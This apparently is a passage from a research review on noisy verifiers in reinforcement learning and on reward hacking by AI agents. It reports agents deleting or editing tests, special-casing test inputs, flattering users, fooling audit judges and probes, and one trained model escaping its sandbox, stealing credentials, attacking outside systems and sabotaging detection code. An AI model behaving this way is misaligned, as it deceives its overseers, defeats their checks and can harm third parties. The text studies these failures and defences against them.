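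The factor 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so the observed pass rate is the same whatever the agent does. A coin flip and a verifier that accepts everything both have a J of 0. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and training on its verdicts makes the agent worse.

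### How often verifiers err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that such a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas b is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker had accepted as many answers as it rejected, all of them correct, b would be about 28%. The checker's settings also affect its verdicts. In Xin's tests, two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers.

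Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones, although there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled 2,000 answers, half of them correct. The best judge was right about 95.8% of them, which makes J about 0.92. On 1,000 harder answers, chosen because models disagreed about them, the best judge was right 72.6% of the time, hardly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

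These figures come from fixed sets of answers, but an agent's answers change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked false positives as models trained on short Python problems with weak tests. At the start, the weak tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that fuller tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong. The share of false positives did not grow in any of the three model families, and it shrank in one. The weak tests inflated the training reward but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

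Verifier errors also tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors on a small model's attempts at the same problem. With that correlation, averaging over eight attempts reduces the error only as much as averaging over 1.7 independent ones would. Some of the correlation may come from the problem's difficulty, which all the attempts share.

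### Correcting the reward

If the trainer knows a and b, it can undo the predictable shift. Let r be the verdict, 1 or 0. The corrected reward is

R = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

The average verdict on a correct answer is 1 − b, so its average corrected reward is (1 − b − a) / (1 − a − b) = 1. The average verdict on a wrong answer is a, so its average corrected reward is 0. A perfect verifier would give these same rewards, so the correction is unbiased. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14.

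However, dividing by J multiplies the variance of the reward by 1/J², which is about 2 in this example. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.5, J would be 0.1, so accepted answers would earn 6 and rejected ones −4, and the variance would be 100 times as large. The average would still be right, but the trainer would need about 100 times as many attempts to estimate it equally well.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's average removes the −a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the division by J, so the advantages are the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also from 2025, presents a similar method and shows that it is exactly unbiased only if the trainer leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

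Cai and colleagues also propose a second correction that needs only b. It gives each accepted attempt a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of b − 1. With the same error rates, a correct answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. This correction doesn't divide by J, so a small J does not inflate the variance.

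To test both corrections, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems and flipped the verdicts at random, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on correct verdicts. When they supplied wrong values of a and b, the first correction did worse if those values overstated the noise, while the second's performance hardly changed.

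In a harder test, a was 0.2, while b was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. The two corrections raised the average to 31.2% and 31.9%. Part of that gain may come from skipping GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards, which the corrected runs also do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

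The gains were smaller with a real checker's errors. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. Then about 60 of the 600 rejections would be wrong, and b would be about 60/460, or 13%. With this estimate, the second correction raised the average score of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using a language model as the only judge was much worse. The largest of the four models, with 7 billion parameters, reached 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the checker.

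The estimate assumes that the second opinion is right and that a, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, is zero. This rate is harder to measure because a wrongly accepted answer looks like any other success. An observed pass rate of 45% could mean a true rate of 50% with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, or a true rate of 45% with a perfect verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect or identify wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some attempts with an independent check of correctness. An audit goes out of date because a and b change as the agent's answers change.

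### Does noise change where training ends?

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically how random verifier errors affect training with GRPO. They treat each problem as a choice between correct and wrong ways of answering, and find that the direction in which GRPO moves probability between them depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer still falls towards zero, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At a J of 0.5, they estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps.

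The result assumes that errors are random, that each update is small and uses fresh attempts, and that the model has some chance of answering correctly at the start. It also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the model still gives some wrong answers once training settles, and it gives more of them when J is lower.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

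| False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. But every noisy run was still performing worse than the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show that the noisy runs would eventually have matched it. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

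False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. One likely reason is that the model started with few correct answers. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, only about one in six of the programs accepted at the start was correct, compared with all of them when a = 0.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate a lot of random noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with probability p, inverted every test result in a group of attempts. When p was 0.2 or less, the score late in training was within 1 point of the score from training without noise. At 0.3, it was 2 points lower. There were few runs, and at 0.2 the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

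Inverting a whole group reverses its advantages exactly, so if each group is inverted with probability p, the advantages are on average 1 − 2p times their clean values, or 60% when p is 0.2. Inverting individual attempts appeared to do more damage. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 for clean training and 0.883 for inverting whole groups. In groups of eight, inverting each attempt with 10% probability affects 57% of groups, while inverting whole groups at the same rate affects only 10%.

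Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that this does more lasting harm. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a model's wrong answers as the key. When every answer in the key was wrong, the trained model scored 9 points lower than with a correct key on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When 10% were wrong, average accuracy across their benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. When half were wrong, none of the modified algorithms they tried, including Cai and colleagues' second correction, did much better than ordinary GRPO.

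Human errors caused similar harm. Of 600 training questions about turning English into database queries, 372 had faulty reference answers. Five models trained on the original set were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected version.

The two sets of results are compatible, because J can be positive on average but negative on some problems. If the key to one problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to it, so b is 1 and J is −a. More training then makes the agent more likely to give the wrong answer in the key, even if J averages well above zero across the whole training set. Rad and colleagues' theory therefore gives no reason to think that wrong answer keys are harmless.

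Some systematic verifier errors only delay learning. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models stopped using the format and then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Systematic false positives, however, can stop or reverse learning, because an agent can learn to produce wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

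Even if wrong verdicts only delay learning, the delay matters when a developer can run only a limited number of training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which had a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Those runs also lacked GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

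### Improvement under random rewards

A coin flip has a J of 0, so training a model on coin flips should not improve it. *Spurious Rewards*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported an exception. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

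Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on each update favours habits the model already has. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the limit applies. A token at 90% never reaches its limit, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of code, which tends to help it with mathematics.

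Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group of researchers calculated that the effect of the update limit is too small to explain the improvement. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. The disagreement remains unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and update limits.

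Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on incorrect answer keys. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, training on the rest worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. Such a reward can raise a score by teaching the model to put its answer where the checker reads it.

An improvement after training therefore does not prove that the reward contained useful information about the task. To check this, a developer can train the same model with random rewards and with format-only rewards and compare the gains. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using more than one model family and testing on problems published after the models were trained.

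### Luck in single outcomes

Even an accurate verdict on one event is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose one agent gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, the first forecast made it only 1.4 times as likely as the second did. Even if 70% is exactly right, the first agent gets the worse Brier score 30% of the time. The first agent's average lead in Brier score would take about 84 independent events like this to reach twice its standard error, or about 1,300 if the second agent had said 65%.

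The same luck affects training. Suppose two attempts forecast 60% and 80% for an event whose true chance is 70%, so both are equally good. If the reward is the Brier score and the baseline is their average score, the advantages are as follows.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage of the 60% forecast | Advantage of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| The event does not happen | 30% | +0.14 | −0.14 |

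Each forecast's average advantage is zero, as it should be, but every update favours one of them. The baseline removes the luck that the two forecasts share, such as the low scores both get when the event does not happen, but the outcome still affects which forecast scores higher.

Making more attempts at the same forecast does not help with this either, because every attempt depends on the same outcome. More attempts do reduce the noise from sampling the policy, which Rad and colleagues show falls with the square root of the number of attempts. In coding, by contrast, each attempt produces its own program and gets its own test result.

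A trainer with a limited number of forecasts should therefore spread them over many events. Suppose the luck of the event and the variation between attempts each contribute a variance of 1. If 512 forecasts cover 64 events with eight attempts each, the variance of their average is 1/64 + 1/512, or about 0.018. If they cover eight events with 64 attempts each, it is 1/8 + 1/512, or about 0.127, which is about seven times as large. The benefit is this large only if the events are independent.

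Larger batches reduce the effect of luck in the same way. Quadrupling the number of independent events per update halves the noise. Smaller updates also help, because good and bad luck can cancel out before the policy moves far. Both methods use more events for the same amount of change in the policy.

Training on more events does not correct for errors in resolving them. If a resolver makes random errors, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is the probability that the resolver will report a yes, rather than the true probability, q. That probability is a + (1 − a − b)q, where a is the chance that the resolver reports a yes when the answer is no, and b is the chance that it reports a no when the answer is yes. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the best forecast for an event with a 98% chance is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.98, or about 93%. An agent trained on enough of these verdicts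 would learn to be underconfident about nearly certain events.

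## Rewards earned without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning reward without accomplishing what the designers wanted. For example, an agent that hides a bug from the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes it. This false positive is a systematic error, and training reinforces the behavior that caused it. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says a solution in an evaluation is a problem if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

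### How training spreads a rare exploit

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts use an exploit that always passes the tests. The other 99% are honest and pass 30% of the time. After each round, training reweights the two behaviours by their pass rates. If the exploit's share is x, its share in the next round is

x′ = x / (x + 0.3(1 − x))

| Round | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
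|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 5 | 81% | 86% | 6% |

Over four rounds, the pass rate more than doubles, while the share of attempts that solve the task falls by more than half. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think training was going very well.

An exploit can be too rare for testers to notice and still spread. If one attempt in 10,000 uses it, a tester who reads 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none. Five million attempts, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training, would include about 500 exploits even if the exploit never became more common. An exploit that starts 100 times rarer needs only about four more rounds to reach half of all attempts, because each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by 1/0.3.

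Testers also examine an agent that training will soon change. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on using collective rewards to train organisations of agents, says the team audited every environment before training began. During training, the team still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some published environments left the answer where an agent could find it. Others had broken tasks, such as problems with no description, so not all 305 fixes addressed exploits.

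The example simplifies real training, in which honest attempts also improve and an exploit that the agent never tries cannot spread. The exploit's advantage also depends on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the exploit would take about 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests. The model cheated less when the training set included easier problems.

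### What agents exploit

Some agents tamper with the check itself. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a complaint from a developer who asked an assistant to fix a failing program, only for the assistant to delete the failing test. The agent at Amazon that bypassed its tests through a configuration file did something similar.

In other cases the check works as designed, but an agent can pass it without doing the job. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an agent that built web pages, which a language-model judge scored from screenshots and source code. The agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the team replaced this judge with one that clicked through the page in a browser, the code stopped growing and the agent did better on test tasks.

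An agent can also gain by influencing which tasks count. If a forecasting agent can choose its own questions and picks only events with a 99% chance of happening, its average Brier score is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an equally honest forecaster that picks events with a 50% chance. Composer similarly influenced which tasks counted by making broken tool calls, which removed likely failures from its training data.

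When the reward comes from people, an agent can learn to please them instead of helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The usual evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

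In the medical chat environment that Wong and colleagues built, a model can score well by always agreeing with the patient. The patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong, so a model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.75. A model that ignores the patient's suggestion has to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well, assuming its mistakes don't happen to match the patient's.

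*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, studies some of the same problems using four small games. The games gave models a chance to exploit a proxy measure, tamper with the reward, grade themselves or follow rules only in certain contexts. The models often learned to do these things without being told to look for loopholes.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

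It is hard to measure how often agents cheat, because cheating that passes the tests looks like honest success. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. In one problem, for example, the correct answer to an input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

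The researchers made two versions of each task. One changes a single expected result, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. A language model wrote the changes. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers discarded an altered test if either the original fix or an empty patch could pass it, which left 349 tasks. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

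OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. The SWE-bench tasks were larger and gave agents more files to change, but agents also had more tools there, so task size may not explain the whole difference.

Agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test and gave it a special answer, changed how the program compared values, or made the program return different results on successive calls. Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, so blocking only test edits would have stopped much less of their cheating.

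On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it end the attempt by flagging the task for a person lowered the rate further, to 9%. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up.

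Contradictory tasks may have confused some agents about which instruction mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified matching a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* raises a different objection, arguing that impossible tasks show whether models exploit bad specifications, not whether they cheat on real work. It was written by the team behind GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make software run faster, and reports that models exploited the evaluation on GSO's realistic tasks as well.

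The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found models cheating without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the exercise. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because a language model checked the runs and may have missed cases.

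### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Two experiments at Anthropic suggest that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead an agent to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

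After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about normal training is that the hints guaranteed the model would find the exploits.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew an agent could exploit. They call this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer that made little effort to prevent cheating. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and went much further in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's infrastructure after describing that infrastructure as real.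 It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader appeared to want it.

The earlier version of the model from which this training began never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests. That comparison alone cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much additional training, but the pattern of misbehaviour fits reward hacking closely. The trained model's written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader, and the model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, whereas the 2025 model did sabotage research code. Cheating in training therefore does not always seem to lead to the same faults.

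Hacker-Opus was also hard to catch because it behaved well when it saw no grader, and ordinary alignment tests seldom offer a score to pursue. Qi and colleagues based some of their simulations on a real event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

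### Hiding and isolating the verifier

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from tailoring its code to them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell too, because tests also help an honest agent find out what it is supposed to build. A developer can instead keep some tests visible and hold others back for the final score. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured cheating on programming problems with held-out tests, with language-model judges and by detecting edits to the test files. Held-out tests improved detection only slightly, while a judge worked very well in unambiguous cases.

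Held-out tests also cannot detect when an agent has copied a correct fix from somewhere else. In the training data that the Qwen Team examined, the agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of these, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The copied code may be good, but training on these attempts teaches the agent to look up answers, which won't help it fix a new bug that has no published solution.

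Isolation keeps the agent away from the verifier, the program that grades it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, runs the verifier in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files, so the agent cannot change the verifier while it runs. The agent can still put something in the files that affects the tests, as the agent at Amazon did, so the verifier also has to restore any test or configuration file that the agent should not have touched. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and undid any edits before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but not against agents that wrote special answers for the tests.

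The Qwen Team removed later versions of the code from each task's history and cut off internet access where the task did not need it. Tampering then stopped helping agents pass. Attempts in which the agent interfered with the tests passed 47% of the time, and those in which it interfered with the grading software passed 41%, compared with an average of 60%. Part of that gap may exist because an agent that is already failing has more reason to tamper.

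Developers can also have an agent attack the environments before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent whose only job was to find exploits in the training environments. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. The developers fixed these and reran the agent until it could no longer exploit any environment. This is stronger evidence that the environments are secure than a human review that found nothing, but it holds only against that agent, and training may produce one that searches better.

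### Combining signals and auditing attempts

As with using several models to resolve the same question, adding a second signal helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of exploits will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent.

How the trainer combines the signals matters as much as how many there are. *Multi-step SWE* scores an agent's attempt to speed up a library by multiplying two values, one for correct output and one for reaching the target speed. Each is 0 or 1, so a fast but wrong program scores 0. The biography-writing environment of Wong and colleagues instead adds up scores for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, so a model can gain more from inventing facts than it loses in accuracy. Adding a signal also caused problems at OpenAI, where user ratings weakened the effect of a signal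 that had been working.

An audit checks how the agent earned its reward, usually by having a language model read the whole attempt. It makes sense to audit rewarded attempts first because training will reinforce them. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench tasks. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Asking the agent itself is no substitute for an audit, because models in AISI's tests described their prohibited actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

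Wong and colleagues penalised every attempt that the audit flagged in their coding environment, with ten training runs for each setup, but most runs still ended in cheating. The model had learned to get past the judge. In 29% of its exploits, it added an explanation after the code that made the cheating look innocent, compared with 5% without a judge. A probe, which looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, did no better. The model first found exploits that the probe missed and later changed its internal activity so that the probe missed more.

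The researchers then simulated monitors whose errors were purely random, leaving the model no pattern to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, they estimate that an exploit earned 0.8 on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. Whether the agent can learn where the monitor fails matters more.

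Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also gave the model more information about the monitor and led to more evasion. Wong and colleagues chose monitors and penalties with this tradeoff in mind, and in some setups they brought cheating in their medical and biography environments down to its level before training. The results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and a larger one could be better at evasion. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using audits to fix the environment, as the *Avalon-M1* team did, instead of penalizing the model for every flag.

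### Changing the instructions used in training

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a defence that accepts some cheating but tries to stop it from leading to other misbehaviour. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the training instructions told the model that exploiting the reward was allowed. This greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while instructions that strictly forbade cheating increased it. The researchers favour the explanation that a model that cheats despite a ban learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission learns something narrower.

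Zhong and colleagues found in *ImpossibleBench* that stricter instructions made GPT-5 cheat less, but they gave those instructions to a finished model and did not reward it for cheating. In the Anthropic study, the model kept cheating despite the ban, and training rewarded the cheating. A ban can therefore help if the agent obeys it, but do harm if the agent earns rewards by ignoring it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the main result in separate experiments. Models given permission to cheat had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to teach the same idea through made-up documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to profess this belief, even in debates with a critic, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

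Inoculation does not stop the cheating, so the agent still earns rewards for work it has not done. It may also make some of the misbehaviour harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide such behaviour unless the context triggers it, so a model could look safe until a prompt resembles its training. Anthropic uses inoculation as a backstop for exploits that its other defences miss.

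### Rewarding each step by approval

Some exploits take several steps, and the early steps may look harmless. An agent that writes its own tests and then the code to pass them can learn to write easy tests, because they make the later reward more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving the first step credit for the later reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed to cut that connection in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Each step earns its own immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the step looks for the future. Rewards from later steps don't count toward it. Suppose an agent writes a test and then tries to pass it, succeeding 30% of the time if the test is demanding and every time if it is trivial. With ordinary reinforcement learning, writing the demanding test earns an average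 of 0.3 and writing the trivial one earns 1. Under MONA, if the overseer gives the demanding test 0.8 and the trivial one 0.1, writing the demanding test earns more, so the agent has no reason to write the trivial one.

The researchers tried MONA on this testing task and two others, including a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera to get rewarded repeatedly for the same job. Agents learned the multi-step exploits under ordinary training but not under MONA. The experiments were small, however, and the method has drawbacks that are likely to grow with the task. A person or model has to judge every step, and if this overseer fails to see the value of an unusual but good step, the agent won't learn it. The agent can therefore plan only as far ahead as the overseer can. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit in a single step, or stop an agent from learning to flatter its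 overseer.

### Updating the verifier as the agent learns

The Qwen Team argues that any verifier will need replacing as the agent improves, so it updated its monitor during training. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network use and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward for attempts that matched. At intervals, a reviewing agent read recent attempts, mainly those that had passed or set off the monitor, and looked for new shortcuts. The team added recurring ones to the list before training continued.

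The team then compared the model trained this way with one trained without the monitor, on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows why the pass rate is a poor guide here. The unmonitored model passed more tests, but over 40% of its passes involved a shortcut. During its training, the share of honest passes eventually fell sharply even as it kept passing the tests.

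The same monitor shaped the training and classified passes as clean or not. If the agent learned a shortcut that was not on the list, passes that used it would count as clean. The experience of Wong and colleagues makes this a serious possibility, and an audit by a different method would have made the 0.6% more convincing. The rise in clean passes is still encouraging, since an agent that had only stopped cheating would not necessarily have solved more tasks.

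Frequent updates to a verifier can also introduce errors. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for training robots and other agents on their own checked attempts, requires the verifier to stay independent of the model whose actions it judges, because otherwise it would confirm that model's mistakes. The paper also requires developers to test each change to the verifier on a separate set of cases before adopting it.

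### Does every fixed reward fail in the end?

The Qwen Team concludes from its work that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that every verifier measures a stand-in for what people want, and that a stronger agent finds more of the places where the two differ. The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can decide every interesting property of every program. The theorem gives the conclusion little support, because it applies equally to programs by weak and strong agents and doesn't prevent a check from being right about a particular task.

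The claim is too strong if taken literally. A program that checks two proposed factors by multiplying them will work no matter how capable the agent becomes, as long as the agent can't access the computer that runs it. The claim is more plausible for tasks such as fixing software or advising a patient, where the check covers only part of what people want.

Observers disagree about whether stronger agents cheat more. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways and that cheating on tests is increasing. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability across the five models it tested, and attributes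 much of the difference in cheating to how developers trained the models.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave models from several developers 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing a TechCrunch story of December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra is among the most capable models available, so a highly capable model does not have to cheat often.

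Such rates depend heavily on the test. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, which leaves a file with the finished answer where the agent can find it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, cheating rates among the models tested ranged from 48.2% for an earlier version of Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The instructions did not forbid using the file, so an agent might see some of what CheatBench counts as cheating as sensible use of available material. Rates also varied with the type of work. Claude Fable 5.1 used the shortcut in 5% of the game tasks and in every task that involved complex reports or knowledge questions.

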